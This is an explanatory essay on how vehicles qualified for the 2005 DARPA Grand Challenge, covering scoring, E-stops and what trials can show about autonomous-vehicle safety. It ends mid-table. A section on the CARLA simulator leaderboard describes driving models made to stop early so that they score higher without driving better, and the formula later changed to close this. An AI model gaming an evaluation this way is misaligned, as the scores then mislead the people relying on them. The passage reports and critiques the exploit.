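# Qualifying runs in the DARPA Grand Challenge and what public trials can show about the safety of autonomous vehicles

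## The desert race and the stages of selection before it

The DARPA Grand Challenge was a series of prize races for driverless vehicles. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, held them in 2004, 2005 and 2007. The vehicles carried nobody, and after the start their own computers did all the steering, braking and accelerating, with no driving instructions from people.

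The 2005 race covered 132 miles of desert near the California-Nevada border on 8 and 9 October. DARPA chose the 23 starters from 43 vehicles at the National Qualification Event (NQE), an eight-day trial in which the vehicles drove repeatedly over a short course inside the California Speedway, a racetrack in Fontana. DARPA published results for the individual runs, so anyone can compare how a vehicle did on the track with how it did in the desert a few days later. That comparison bears on how much a few good runs on a known course can prove about driverless cars and other autonomous systems.

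### The races of 2004 and 2005

In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2001, Congress set a target for a third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. DARPA used a prize race to speed up the technology's development. In its report to Congress on the 2005 race, DARPA (2006) listed three goals, which did not include safety around other people. It wanted to accelerate progress in sensors, navigation and control software, to demonstrate that a vehicle could cross rugged ground at militarily useful distances and speeds, and to attract people who had never worked on a defence project.

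In the first race, on 13 March 2004, 15 vehicles attempted a 142-mile route through the Mojave Desert for a $1 million prize. The best vehicle covered only about 7 miles, one hit a fence, and some never moved. DARPA announced a second race with a $2 million prize.

Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished, four of them within the ten-hour limit, according to DARPA's race website. Stanley, a modified Volkswagen Touareg from Stanford University, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes at an average of 19.1 mph. Two vehicles from Carnegie Mellon University came next, followed by one from a Louisiana insurance company, and the four times were within 37 minutes of each other. The fifth finisher, an Oshkosh truck named TerraMax, had covered about 80 miles by sunset on the first day, when DARPA halted it for the safety of the crew following it. TerraMax sat overnight with its engine running and completed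 the route the next day, in a total time of 12 hours and 51 minutes. All but one of the 23 starters got farther than the best vehicle of 2004.

DARPA chose the route to resemble a military supply run. It included a dry lake bed, gravel utility roads, broken pavement, underpasses and more than 50 turns of at least 90 degrees. Beer Bottle Pass, near the end, was a steep, narrow descent with a sheer drop at the side. In many places, a vehicle that strayed from the middle of the track would sink into soft sand.

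A person could have driven the course in an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup, though it was hard for a computer. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006), the winning Stanford team's account of its vehicle, reports that DARPA told the teams this beforehand and that the Stanford team concluded it should treat the race as a software problem. The race also left out most of what makes ordinary driving dangerous. Vehicles started five minutes apart, and when a fast one caught up with a slow one, DARPA officials paused the slow one by radio, so the fast one only had to get round a stationary object.

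### From 195 applications to 43 vehicles

According to The Register's *DARPA figures out how to run a $2m robot race* (2004), a flood of late entries before the 2004 race led DARPA to limit the contest to about 25 teams that had sent in early technical papers, and many people thought this favoured rich and well-publicised teams. DARPA therefore had reason to choose the 2005 field carefully. It planned to look at working vehicles, first on film, then at the teams' own sites, then side by side.

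| Stage | Teams in | What DARPA judged | Who judged | Teams through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 136 (of 195 applicants) | Five criteria, applied to a five-minute film | At least two technical staff per film, with a review by senior management | 118 |
| Site visit, May 2005 | 118 | Three runs on a course of about 200 metres, plus the team's management plan | Two government staff per visit | 40, with 9 alternates |
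| Second site visit, August 2005 | 9 | The alternates' vehicles again | DARPA staff | 3 |
| NQE, September and October 2005 | 43 | Safety checks, then repeated runs on a course of about 2.5 miles | DARPA officials | 23 |

The 195 applications came from 36 US states and three other countries, and only 35 of the teams had tried for the 2004 race. Applying took little effort, and 59 of the applicants never sent in the video that DARPA required next, so the first big reduction in the field came from teams dropping out.

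Two of the five criteria for the videos, compliance with the rules and demonstrated navigation and sensing, concerned what was already on film or on the vehicle. For the other three, staff had to predict whether the vehicle's platform would suit the desert, whether its sensors and navigation equipment would be capable enough, and whether it had the potential to complete the route. Teams also chose what to film and which take to send. Neither the predictions nor the choice of footage mattered very much, because DARPA turned down only 18 of the 136 teams, or 13 percent.

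Most eliminations happened at the site visit stage. Each visit lasted two and a half hours. The team chose the location, but DARPA standardised the course, and its staff placed obstacles on it at random positions. They assessed whether the vehicle stayed inside the boundaries, detected and avoided the obstacles, and took the turns at a reasonable speed. They also assessed how the team had organised its people, planning, money and vehicle operations, which was a judgement of the engineers and only indirectly of the vehicle. DARPA combined the numbers and judgements into a ranking but did not publish its method for doing so.

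In June 2005 the agency named 40 semi-finalists, among them universities, companies, private individuals and a high school, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA picks 40 semi-finalists for robot race* (2005) reported. Nine more teams got the chance to improve their vehicles over the summer, and three of those passed a second visit. Counting both rounds, the site visits eliminated 75 of 118 teams, or 64 percent. The evidence from driving amounted to some 600 metres per vehicle per visit. (DARPA later wrote that scores at the early stages correlated well with later results, though it gave no figures.)

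Technical papers, which had caused the trouble in 2004, now counted for much less in selection. Every team had to write one describing its vehicle's architecture, sensors and testing plan. The Register described a plan in which DARPA would judge these papers between the site visits and the live trial. But in its report to Congress, DARPA did not list the papers as a selection stage and presented them as a way for teams to learn from one another.

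### Twenty-five places

The event permit and the practical difficulty of running the desert race limited the field to 25 vehicles, largely regardless of how many were good enough. The permit came from the Bureau of Land Management, the federal agency in charge of the public land that much of the route crossed. DARPA built its selection process around this limit. At a conference for prospective entrants in August 2004, before anyone at the agency could have known how many vehicles would work, DARPA (2004) announced that 40 teams would reach the NQE and 20 would reach the race.

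The quota meant that DARPA had to rank the vehicles as well as pass or fail each one against a fixed standard, because it might have to turn away some that had met every requirement. This nearly happened. On 4 October 2005, with a day of the NQE left, 22 vehicles had completed the course and DARPA still planned to choose 20, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *22 robots finish racecourse in DARPA semifinal* (2005), so finishing was no longer enough to decide who went to the desert. The next day DARPA named 23 finalists, three more than planned and two fewer than the permit allowed.

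During the first day of runs, DARPA said that it might remove obstacles if many vehicles were failing, or add obstacles if every vehicle was passing, as Tom's Hardware's *DARPA Grand Challenge update #1* reported from the track. This is sensible for an organiser who has to rank 43 vehicles, because a course that all of them complete, or none of them, gives no way to tell them apart. It would be strange in a test of whether a vehicle met some standard, because the standard would then depend on how good the entrants were.

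DARPA also needed the ranking to set the starting order in the desert. The best performers at the NQE started first, which kept faster vehicles from catching slower ones too often. Princeton University's vehicle left the NQE as the tenth seed, according to *2005 Grand Challenge*, the history kept by PAVE, the university's autonomous-vehicle group. Only TerraMax lost its place in the order, because of its size and weight.

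### The safety checks and the E-stop

Before a vehicle could make a scored run, it had to pass a safety inspection. Officials walked round it while it stood still, then watched it move at 10 mph. They also tested its E-stop, the radio device that let DARPA staff stop it remotely. The checks were pass-or-fail, and a team with a faulty E-stop had to fix it before running.

DARPA lent the teams their E-stop units, much of which it had bought for the 2004 race and refurbished. The fullest description of the device is in DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules*, written in 2003 for that first race. In normal mode, the vehicle's own computers brought it to a prompt stop, kept every system powered and resumed driving when the signal ended, so officials could pause one vehicle to let another pass. The disable mode was for a vehicle that had ignored a normal stop or been thrown out of the race. It cut the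 propulsion and as many other systems as necessary to ensure that the vehicle shut down. The 2003 rules also required a manual stop that a bystander could find and operate from any side, even with the vehicle moving at walking pace. One team at the 2005 trial built its manual stop into the rear door handles of its Volkswagen to avoid spoiling the paintwork with a red button.

In the October 2005 race, a pickup truck carrying a DARPA crew and an E-stop transmitter followed each vehicle. The crew, or officials at the command centre, stopped the vehicle if they saw a dangerous situation developing. The public's safety therefore depended on a remote route, human observers and a radio link, not on any finding that the vehicles drove safely.

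The inspection showed very little about how well a vehicle could drive. By the end of the first day, sixteen vehicles had passed it and made a run, and nine had failed to complete the course. One of them, an egg-shaped vehicle called Tommy, ran into hay bales and wedged some underneath itself. Its computer did not detect the problem and pushed the engine to full power until smoke from the spinning wheels drifted into the press area, according to Tom's Hardware. Tommy had a working E-stop, which was intended for situations like this.

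### What the teams knew about the route

In both events, vehicles followed a route file supplied by DARPA. The file listed waypoints by latitude and longitude, and gave a width and a speed limit for each straight segment between them. The segments and their widths defined a corridor, and a vehicle that strayed well outside it risked disqualification. The race file held 2,935 waypoints, about one every 72 metres on average, with closer spacing in the turns. The corridor was 3 to 30 metres wide. Thrun and colleagues put the speed limits at between 5 and 50 mph, while DARPA gave a range of 10 to 40 mph.

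Because the file supplied the route, a vehicle had only to locate itself, find the drivable surface inside the corridor, and detect obstacles. At the 2004 conference, DARPA's programme manager, Ron Kurjanowicz, warned teams not to switch off their sensors, because the agency would put obstacles on the route that would stop any vehicle that failed to detect them. At the NQE, a 100-foot tunnel blocked the satellite signal, so vehicles had to track their position by other means for a short stretch.

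The speed limits also reduced how much the vehicles could compete on speed. DARPA estimated that a vehicle driving at the limit the whole way would need about six hours. Stanley took less than an hour longer, so a faster vehicle could not have beaten it by much.

The two events differed mainly in when the teams got the file. For the NQE, DARPA handed it out in advance. Teams could study the course, and since each had three or more chances to drive it, they could repair or reprogram a vehicle after one run and try again on the same ground. They worked on their vehicles in the garages for twelve hours a day or longer. For the race, DARPA kept the route secret until two hours before the start, and from the end of July it had closed the surrounding area to the teams so that nobody could practise there. Some teams used the two hours to go over the route with maps and aerial photographs and adjust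 the planned path by hand, but there was no time to drive any of it.

Teams therefore earned good scores at the NQE on a course they had got to know. The race gave them one attempt on unfamiliar ground, over a far greater distance than even four complete NQE runs, which totaled only about ten miles.

### Three claims that a trial might support

People who watch a vehicle complete a course may conclude that it can do the task, that it is better than its rivals, or that it is safe. Each conclusion needs a different kind of evidence, and the 2005 events provide much more evidence for some than for others.

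A *capability claim* is the claim that a system can do a task at all. One genuine, unaided success is enough to establish it. Five vehicles drove themselves through a 132-mile DARPA desert route in October 2005, and no vehicle had come close to that before. DARPA was right to tell Congress that the result showed conclusively that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at militarily relevant distances and speeds. The eighteen vehicles that broke down or got stuck do not weaken this conclusion. But the claim is modest, because it does not cover how often the same vehicle would succeed if it tried again.

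A *comparative claim* is the claim that one system is better than another. Testing it requires the rivals to face the same course in the same conditions, often enough for luck to even out. The NQE came reasonably close to providing equal conditions, although the high winds and occasional dust storms of the opening day cannot have affected every vehicle equally. The race itself was run only once, which left much to luck. The Carnegie Mellon vehicle H1ghlander started first and led for about 100 miles, until mechanical trouble slowed it and Stanley passed it. Stanley won the prize fairly, but no one can know from a single race whether it would have won a second one the following week.

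A ranking also doesn't show how good the best entrants are, because the top entrants fill a quota whether the field is strong or weak. According to *Grand Challenge*, DARPA's short history of the races, the 15 vehicles that started in 2004 had come through a qualifying round at the same speedway, and none got past the eighth mile.

A *safety claim* is the claim that a system's rate of harmful failure is acceptably low. Before anyone can test it, someone has to decide what counts as harm, in what conditions the system will operate, and how much harm per mile or per hour is tolerable. Testing it then means counting failures over a large amount of driving. A few successful runs are almost no evidence, because a vehicle that causes a serious accident once in a thousand runs and one that does so once in a million will both very probably complete four runs without a serious accident.

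A scoring system designed for the other two claims can also leave out the events that matter most for safety. On the first day of the NQE, TerraMax turned right as soon as it left the gate and hit a concrete wall, moving it several inches, while officials shouted a warning to the workers at the next gate. It then spent about four minutes going back and forth to get between two metal barriers before finishing the course. Tom's Hardware listed it among the day's seven successful teams. That is reasonable as evidence of capability, since the truck finished, but a safety inspector would have wanted to know much more about the collision.

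The E-stop makes the record even harder to interpret in this respect. When a crew halts a vehicle that is heading for something, the run ends before anyone can see whether the vehicle would have corrected itself. The record then shows only a stop, which could reflect either a near-disaster or an official's nervousness.

DARPA stated in its 2003 rules that it "makes no representation as to the safety of any Vehicle", whatever inspections or demonstrations it required. Three years later, after five vehicles had finished a desert race, it told Congress that a vehicle able to operate safely in all environments "remains a challenge", and gave the example of city streets with soldiers on foot nearby.

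## How a qualifying run was scored: gates, obstacles and time

For each run at the NQE, DARPA recorded how many gates the vehicle passed, how many obstacles it cleared and how long it took. The course had 50 gates, which were marked passages, and four or five obstacles, such as a parked car, that the vehicle had to get past without touching. DARPA published the results of each run but never explained how it turned them into a ranking.

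### The course

The course ran through the speedway's infield, and traffic cones marked its boundaries. DARPA gave its length as 2.5 miles and PAVE as 2.2, while an announcement carried by Military & Aerospace Electronics during the event gave a range of 2.2 to 2.7. R&D World's *It's Not a Mirage* described "a series of" courses in that range, so DARPA may have changed the layout between runs.

Vehicles started from chutes well outside the corridor in the route file and soon had to drive through a narrow opening that imitated a cattle gate. This tested whether a vehicle could locate itself and steer precisely. Golem 2, a pickup truck entered by the Golem Group and the University of California, Los Angeles, crashed here on its first attempt. *The Golem Group / UCLA Autonomous Ground Vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge* (Mason, Radford and colleagues, 2007) traced the crash mainly to a missing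 decimal point in the calibration of a laser scanner. The software registered obstacles that did not exist, and the truck swerved to avoid them and hit the fence beside the gate. The truck could have driven on over the flattened fence, but its software had no procedure for restarting.

The first obstacles were the two metal barriers that had delayed TerraMax. According to Tom's Hardware, most vehicles had no trouble with them, but the gap was barely wide enough for the truck, so passing through depended on a vehicle's size as well as its sensors.

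Farther on, two rows of hay bales about 50 metres long lined a lane that narrowed from 30 metres to 10. The bales tested whether a vehicle could detect low objects. According to *MITRE Meteor* (Grabowski, Weatherly and colleagues, 2005), the horizontal laser scanners on the MITRE Corporation's converted Ford pickup missed most of the bales. Two roof scanners pointed down at the road kept the truck in the middle of the lane.

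The lane led to the 100-foot tunnel, which DARPA had lined with metal sheets. Meteor could usually track its position without satellites for about 100 metres, over three times the tunnel's length, by measuring the rotation of its drive shaft and steering column. But its heading estimate went wrong as it entered, and its path planner calculated that Meteor was about to hit the left wall when it was slightly right of centre. A separate program that steered directly from the latest laser readings took over and got Meteor through.

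The hill tested whether a vehicle could tell a slope from an obstacle. A horizontal laser scanner detects rising ground as a long line across the road, much as it would detect a wall. Golem 2 also had vertical scanners, which measured the profile of the ground and showed that the slope was drivable. The crest hid objects on the far side, and Golem 2 detected two cones at the foot of an incline only when it was within 20 metres of them.

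The other obstacles included more parked cars, stacks of tyres and tank traps. A vehicle had to detect each one, then plan and follow a path round it inside the corridor. Because the cars were parked, they did not test how a vehicle would react to moving traffic. Fast vehicles could gain time on the straight sections.

The racetrack caused some problems that DARPA had not planned. Mason and colleagues thought that reflective markings at the edge of the asphalt probably caused many of Golem 2's phantom obstacles. Grabowski and colleagues found that Meteor's satellite position jumped by a few metres even when the vehicle was standing still, and they suspected reflections from metal fences and bleachers. A run could also end for a reason unrelated to the course. Overbot, a team that missed the final, recorded that its vehicle stopped on clear ground in its first run because a laptop's connection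 to the vehicle had timed out and shut down the control software. Someone had unplugged the laptop an hour earlier without closing the connection.

### What the three measures recorded

The gate count reflected both how far a vehicle got and how accurately it drove. A vehicle that broke down lost every remaining gate, while one that kept going lost only the gates it missed. A finished run and an unfinished one could therefore get the same gate count. Spirit, Axion Racing's vehicle, passed 36 gates in a run that it finished, and Desert Juggernaut passed 36 in one that it did not.

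An obstacle counted only if the vehicle passed it without contact, so a vehicle that rammed a parked car got the same zero for that obstacle as one that had broken down before reaching it. None of the measures recorded how hard a vehicle hit something. TerraMax lost no more than three gates and one obstacle in any of its runs, including the one on the first day when it hit the concrete wall.

The published results gave a time only for completed runs. A ten-minute run over 2.5 miles averaged 15 mph, at the bottom of the 15 to 20 mph range that DARPA called realistic. TerraMax's slowest run took 27 minutes, an average of under 6 mph.

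DARPA told Congress that it had evaluated vehicles on staying inside the boundaries, avoiding obstacles and finishing quickly, but it did not say how much weight each carried. The three may not have counted equally, and "equally" has no fixed meaning here because the measures have different units. If DARPA had converted gates and obstacles into percentages and averaged them, hitting one of five obstacles would have lowered the score as much as missing ten gates. If it had given one point for each gate and each obstacle, obstacles would have had little effect on the score.

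### The results and the conflicts in the record

The table shows seven of the 43 vehicles, taken from a later compilation of the results on DARPA's website. It lists the gates, obstacles and minutes for each run, with a dash where the vehicle did not finish. The first two runs had four obstacles and the last two had five.

| Vehicle (team) | Worst run | Second worst | Second best | Best run | Finishes | Total gates |
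|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley (Stanford) | 50, 4, 10 | 50, 4, 9 | 50, 5, 11 | 50, 5, 11 | 4 | 200 |
| H1ghlander (Carnegie Mellon) | 47, 3, 10 | 50, 4, 9 | 50, 4, 10 | 50, 5, 10 | 4 | 197 |
| TerraMax (Oshkosh) | 47, 3, 27 | 47, 4, 22 | 49, 4, 21 | 50, 3, 25 | 4 | 193 |
| Spirit (Axion Racing) | 36, 5, 15 | 40, 4, 16 | 40, 2, 12 | 41, 3, 12 | 4 | 157 |
| Desert Tortoise (IVST) | 44, 2, – | 44, 3, 11 | 47, 4, 8 | 49, 4, 11 | 3 | 184 |
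| Kat-5 (Gray Team) | 2, 0, – | 14, 0, – | 15, 0, – | 48, 5, 16 | 1 | 79 |
| Meteor (MITRE) | 0, 0, – | 0, 0, – | 10, 0, – | 44, 5, 21 | 1 | 54 |

The compiler sorted each team's runs from worst to best, so the columns do not follow the order in which the vehicles drove. Golem 2's gate counts were 0, 49, 50 and 31 in the order it drove, but they are listed as 0, 31, 49 and 50, which wrongly suggests steady improvement. Mason and colleagues report that the truck crashed at the first gate, had two very good runs, and crashed again on its fourth attempt, when the path planner chose a route with two impossibly sharp turns and the truck jerked into a concrete barrier.

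Sorting the runs this way also gives the most weight to gates. Spirit cleared five obstacles only in its "worst" run, the one with 36 gates. The compiler dropped the seconds from the times, so Golem 2's run of 9 minutes 32 seconds appears as 9.

DARPA told Congress that 23 teams completed at least one qualifying run, but the compilation lists 28. DARPA may have confused this count with the number of finalists, which was also 23, since the five extra vehicles each finished once but did not go to the desert. It may also have counted before the last runs ended, since its figure on 4 October was 22.

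The accounts also disagree on the number of runs. DARPA wrote that it offered each team "three or more" and that five teams completed all three. The compilation lists four runs per team, with five teams completing all four, and Mason and colleagues also describe four attempts. PAVE counts five runs for Princeton's vehicle, three good and two poor, while the compilation lists two of each. Princeton may have had a repeat run that the compilation leaves out. The vehicle's pass rate, the share of runs it completed, is 60 percent by PAVE's count and 50 percent by the compilation's.

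### Three ways to rank the vehicles

One option is to rank by gates and use time only to break ties. A blogger understood the rules this way in Rossum's Children's *Grand Challenge NQE update* (2005), posted on 1 October, during the event. The standings in the post support that reading, with Mojavaton's vehicle fifth and Sandstorm, one of the two Carnegie Mellon entries, seventh. According to the compilation, Mojavaton's vehicle never cleared more than two obstacles and never finished in under 15 minutes, while Sandstorm always cleared at least four and finished in under 12, so only the gate count could have put Mojavaton ahead. But these were early standings, and DARPA may have used another method for the final ranking.

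Ranking by gates is simple, but one extra gate then outweighs any difference in time, and obstacles do not affect the ranking. TerraMax, with 193 gates, ranks far ahead of Spirit, with 157, no matter how slowly TerraMax drove.

A weighted sum lets a good result on one measure make up for a poor result on another:

score = gates + *b* × obstacles − *c* × minutes

Here *b* is the value of an obstacle in gates, and *c* is the number of gates that a vehicle loses for each minute it takes. TerraMax and Spirit each cleared 14 obstacles over the four runs, so *b* makes no difference between them. TerraMax took 95 minutes in total and Spirit 55. TerraMax therefore has a lead of 36 gates and a deficit of 40 minutes, and the two vehicles tie when *c* is 36/40, or 0.9 gates per minute. With any higher charge, Spirit is ahead. (The missing seconds could move the tie to anywhere between about 0.8 and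 1.)

The results don't show whether a penalty of 0.8 or 1 gate per minute is better. In the desert, TerraMax finished the route but missed the ten-hour limit by almost three hours, while Spirit stopped at 66 miles. This might support a small time penalty for predicting which vehicles would finish, but a judge trying to predict which could win the prize would have had good reason to choose a larger one.

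A weighted sum also needs a rule for unfinished runs, which have no time. Suppose each gate adds one point, each minute subtracts one, and an unfinished run loses no points for time. TerraMax's 27-minute run with 47 gates would then score 20 points before obstacles, but if the truck had stopped just short of the finish with 46 gates, it would have scored 46. To avoid this, the organiser has to assign a time to every unfinished run, and that time also affects the ranking.

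A more cautious method, which needs no weights, ranks one vehicle above another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Applied to the totals of the five vehicles that finished all four runs, this method puts Stanley, H1ghlander and Sandstorm above both TerraMax and Spirit. It cannot rank TerraMax against Spirit, because one passed more gates and the other was faster. It also doesn't fully order the top three, because Stanley passed the most gates but its total time was two minutes longer than that of each Carnegie Mellon vehicle, and the missing seconds could reverse that difference. Few people would dispute the rankings the method produces, but DARPA needed a complete order to fill its places and set the starting sequence, so it had to weigh the measures against each other somehow.

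Any scoring method also needs a rule for combining a team's runs. Spirit beats Kat-5 on total gates, 157 to 79, but on each vehicle's best run, Kat-5 wins by 48 to 41 and also clears more obstacles. Using the best run is reasonable if the team has since fixed the faults that caused the earlier failures, but the total is a better measure of how reliably the vehicle drives.

### A published formula: the CARLA driving score

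CARLA is an open driving simulator that researchers use to test self-driving software. Its organisers run a public leaderboard that ranks entries by a *driving score*, and they publish the formula. Each route's score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. An entry's driving score is the average of its route scores.

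Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the organisers multiplied a car's score by a penalty for each infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completed a route but hit two vehicles scored 100 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 36.

Because penalties multiply, a car on a long route could score higher by stopping early than by driving on. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) worked out when this happens in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*. Suppose that infractions multiply a car's score by a factor *I* for every kilometre it drives, and that the route is *L* kilometres long. After a fraction *x* of the route, the expected score is about 100 × *x* × *I*^(*Lx*). Completion grows steadily with distance while the penalties compound, so the score peaks at *x* = 1/(*L* × ln(1/*I*)) and then falls.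 For a route of about 10.3 kilometres, the peak comes before the finish if *I* is below 0.907.

Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated that their model had an *I* of 0.43, which put its best stopping point at 1.18 kilometres. In tests on CARLA's public validation routes, the model completed 69 percent of the distance and scored 0.96 without early stopping. When they made it stop a little after the first kilometre, it completed 11 percent and scored 5.10, although it drove no better.

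The winners of one track of the 2024 CARLA challenge openly used the same trick of stopping early. *CarLLaVA* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports official scores of 3.93 when their model stopped after 1,300 metres, 6.87 after 2,100 and 6.35 after 2,400. The difference between the last two was probably luck, since three later submissions of each averaged 5.87 and 5.8. The team let the model stop only while it was steering straight, so that it would not stop in a junction where other cars could hit it.

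*PRIBOOT* (2024) also criticised the score as biased against long routes and proposed a measure based on infraction rate. Zimmerlin and colleagues suggested multiplying route completion by the per-kilometre factor *I*, so the penalty would no longer grow with distance.

CARLA acknowledged that entrants were looking for the best moment to stop, and changed the formula in March 2025. Under the current criteria, *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty factor is 1 divided by (1 + the sum of the penalties). Hitting a pedestrian adds 1.0 to the sum, hitting another vehicle 0.7 and running a red light 0.4. A completed route with two vehicle collisions now scores 100/2.4, or about 42. With five, it scores 22, compared with 8 under the old formula.

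A car that commits infractions at a steady rate always scores higher under the new formula the farther it drives. But a car can still score higher by stopping just before an unusually hard stretch. For example, a car that drives half a route cleanly and stops scores 50, while one that goes on to finish but hits two vehicles scores 42. Entrants would find this hard to exploit because the test routes are secret.

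*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) warns that earlier published results for two leading models relied on the old formula, and uses the corrected version without early stopping. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) adopts the score proposed by Zimmerlin and colleagues for long routes but keeps the official one for two benchmarks with shorter routes. One of these, Longest6 v2, has 36 routes of one to two kilometres and still multiplied the penalties when *BLUE* (2026) used it. Early stopping is less of a problem on such short routes. On a 1.5-kilometre route, a car gains by stopping early only if its *I* is below about 0.51, which means losing roughly half its score or more every kilometre.

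At the NQE, DARPA counted successes at gates and obstacles and subtracted nothing for a crash, so a vehicle could not raise either count by stopping early. However, the counts did not distinguish a collision from a breakdown. CARLA's formula does penalise collisions, but any such penalty gives a poor driver some reason to stand still, so the organisers have to reward further driving enough to outweigh the penalty.

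## How the finalists were chosen from the scores

On 4 October 2005, the day before it named the finalists, DARPA announced that it would judge whether vehicles could operate autonomously, follow the course accurately while avoiding obstacles, and move at "militarily relevant rates of speed" (Military & Aerospace Electronics). DARPA's list of the 23 finalists, as printed in R&D World, was in alphabetical order and gave no scores or reasons. In *DARPA selects 23 teams for the 2005 Grand Challenge*, Cheung quotes the agency's director, Anthony Tether, on how much the vehicles had improved since 2004, but not on why 20 teams were eliminated. DARPA's method of choosing therefore has to be inferred from the results.

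### The last four places

Every finalist had finished the course at least once, according to Associated Press' *Robot cars ready for desert race* (2005). The compilation of DARPA's results is consistent with this. It shows that DARPA chose all 19 vehicles with two or more finishes, four of the nine with one finish, and none of the 15 that never finished.

| Vehicle (team) | Minutes in the finished run | Gates in that run | Obstacles in that run | Gates over four runs | Chosen |
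|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kat-5 (Gray Team) | 16 | 48 | 5 | 79 | Yes |
| CajunBot (Team CajunBot) | 16 | 49 | 4 | 96 | Yes |
| Cliff (Virginia Tech) | 17 | 44 | 3 | 65 | Yes |
| Tommy (Team Jefferson) | 18 | 49 | 5 | 111 | No |
| Meteor (MITRE) | 21 | 44 | 5 | 54 | Yes |
| Team Banzai | 21 | 39 | 3 | 61 | No |
| Knight Rider (UCF) | 28 | 47 | 5 | 78 | No |
| AION (Team AION) | 35 | 33 | 3 | 45 | No |
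| Austin Robot Technology | 52 | 45 | 4 | 93 | No |

Ranking the vehicles by number of finishes, then by best time, reproduces 22 of DARPA's 23 choices. The only error is selecting Tommy over Meteor. Ranking by total gates reproduces 21, because it also selects Austin's vehicle over Cliff. Austin's vehicle took 52 minutes to cover about 2.5 miles, roughly walking pace, so DARPA probably gave speed some weight in close cases.

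The high agreement is only weak evidence for either rule, because almost any reasonable method would have admitted the 19 vehicles with several finishes. Only the last four places help distinguish the methods.

### Team Jefferson and MITRE

Tommy was a dune buggy that a small team from Charlottesville, Virginia, had built for about $60,000. In their four runs, ordered from worst to best, Tommy passed 10, 16, 36 and 49 gates, and Meteor passed 0, 0, 10 and 44. Tommy cleared six obstacles and Meteor five. Tommy's finished run was also three minutes faster than Meteor's.

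Any formula that gives points for gates and obstacles and deducts them for time ranks Tommy ahead of Meteor, whatever the weights and whether it uses the best run, the worst run or the total. Yet DARPA eliminated Tommy and chose Meteor for the desert race, where it stopped after 1.1 miles.

The most likely explanation is that the compilation is missing some runs. Grabowski and colleagues, who built Meteor, write that each team had up to six attempts. Meteor failed its first three. In the first, it turned away from the opening gates because its software required a metre of clearance on each side, so the team folded the mirrors and cut the margin to a few inches. In the second, it veered off after 40 metres. The third ended against the tunnel wall, although according to another passage in the same paper, Meteor got through the tunnel on that run. The team then built a mock tunnel, blocked the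 satellite signal with a baseball cap covered in tin foil, and adjusted the software until the vehicle could handle these conditions. Meteor completed its fourth, fifth and sixth runs in 27 minutes each.

The first four of those attempts match the compilation's figures of 0, 0, 10 and 44 gates, although the compilation gives a different time, 21 minutes, for the finished run. It omits the last two attempts. The compilation lists four runs for each vehicle, but other teams' accounts also mention more. PAVE credits Princeton's fifth run with securing its place in the final, and Nagle (2005), in *2005 National Qualification Event recap*, describes five failed runs by Overbot. The Associated Press mentions "four required semifinal runs", so the compilation may omit extra attempts that DARPA gave to teams still in contention.

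Meteor finished three runs in a row if the extra runs are counted. Grabowski and colleagues say that a vehicle needed three complete runs to pass, but this cannot have been a general rule, because Golem 2 became a finalist with two.

Team Jefferson's *About the team* (2014) says that a perfect third run put its vehicle, Tommy, among the top ten, though Tommy's record got worse after that. Teams could follow their standing on DARPA's public online scoreboard, which *DARPA Qualifying Run Results* (jjwiseman, 2005) mentions unkindly. Tommy's top-ten place cannot have come from total gates over three runs each, because Tommy could have passed at most 101 gates by then, and eleven rivals passed more than that in any three of their four listed runs. Either the ranking used something else, such as each vehicle's best run, or some rivals had not yet made their third attempt.

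Then a processing chip failed and Tommy hit a wall at 70 mph, according to The Cavalier Daily's *C'ville team loses in semi-finals in unmanned car race* (2005). The team spent Monday and Tuesday on repairs and ran again on Wednesday, the last day, but did not make the final. The newspaper does not say whether the crash happened during a scored run. If the speed is right, it was more than three times the 15 to 20 mph that DARPA considered realistic. On the first day, Tommy had also run its engine at full power while stuck on hay bales. An official who saw both incidents might well have hesitated to send a crew into the desert behind it. Meteor's known failures were milder, and officials or its own software had stopped it each time.

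DARPA could also have taken both vehicles, since it left two of its 25 permitted places empty. According to its own report to Congress, it had leased 30 pickup trucks to follow the vehicles, so trucks were probably not the limit either. This suggests that the officials objected to Tommy itself, or at least thought it fell below some minimum standard. The crash is an obvious possible reason, but DARPA never confirmed it. Team leader Paul Perrone told The Cavalier Daily that Tommy would have completed the desert course, which he thought easier than expected. He gave no reason for the exclusion and did not dispute it.

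### The starting order

DARPA based the starting order for the desert race on performance at the NQE, so the order gives more information than the list of finalists. Popular Science's *Live Reports from the 2005 Darpa Grand Challenge* (2005) printed the complete order. The other columns come from the compilation, which is missing some runs.

| Start | Vehicle (team) | Finishes | Total gates | Best time (minutes) |
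|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H1ghlander (Carnegie Mellon) | 4 | 197 | 9 |
| 2 | Stanley (Stanford) | 4 | 200 | 9 |
| 3 | Sandstorm (Carnegie Mellon) | 4 | 194 | 9 |
| 4 | Spirit (Axion Racing) | 4 | 157 | 12 |
| 5 | Desert Tortoise (IVST) | 3 | 184 | 8 |
| 6 | DAD (Team DAD) | 2 | 120 | 10 |
| 7 | Golem 2 (Golem Group/UCLA) | 2 | 130 | 9 |
| 8 | Spider (Cornell) | 3 | 158 | 10 |
| 9 | Prospect Eleven (Princeton) | 2 | 107 | 12 |
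| 10 | Dexter (ENSCO) | 2 | 134 | 13 |
| 11 | JackBot (MonsterMoto) | 2 | 108 | 13 |
| 12 | RASCAL (SciAutonics/Auburn) | 3 | 164 | 14 |
| 13 | Rocky (Virginia Tech) | 3 | 155 | 13 |
| 14 | ION (Desert Buckeyes) | 3 | 158 | 16 |
| 15 | Cliff (Virginia Tech) | 1 | 65 | 17 |
| 16 | Kat-5 (Gray Team) | 1 | 79 | 16 |
| 17 | Alice (Caltech) | 3 | 158 | 12 |
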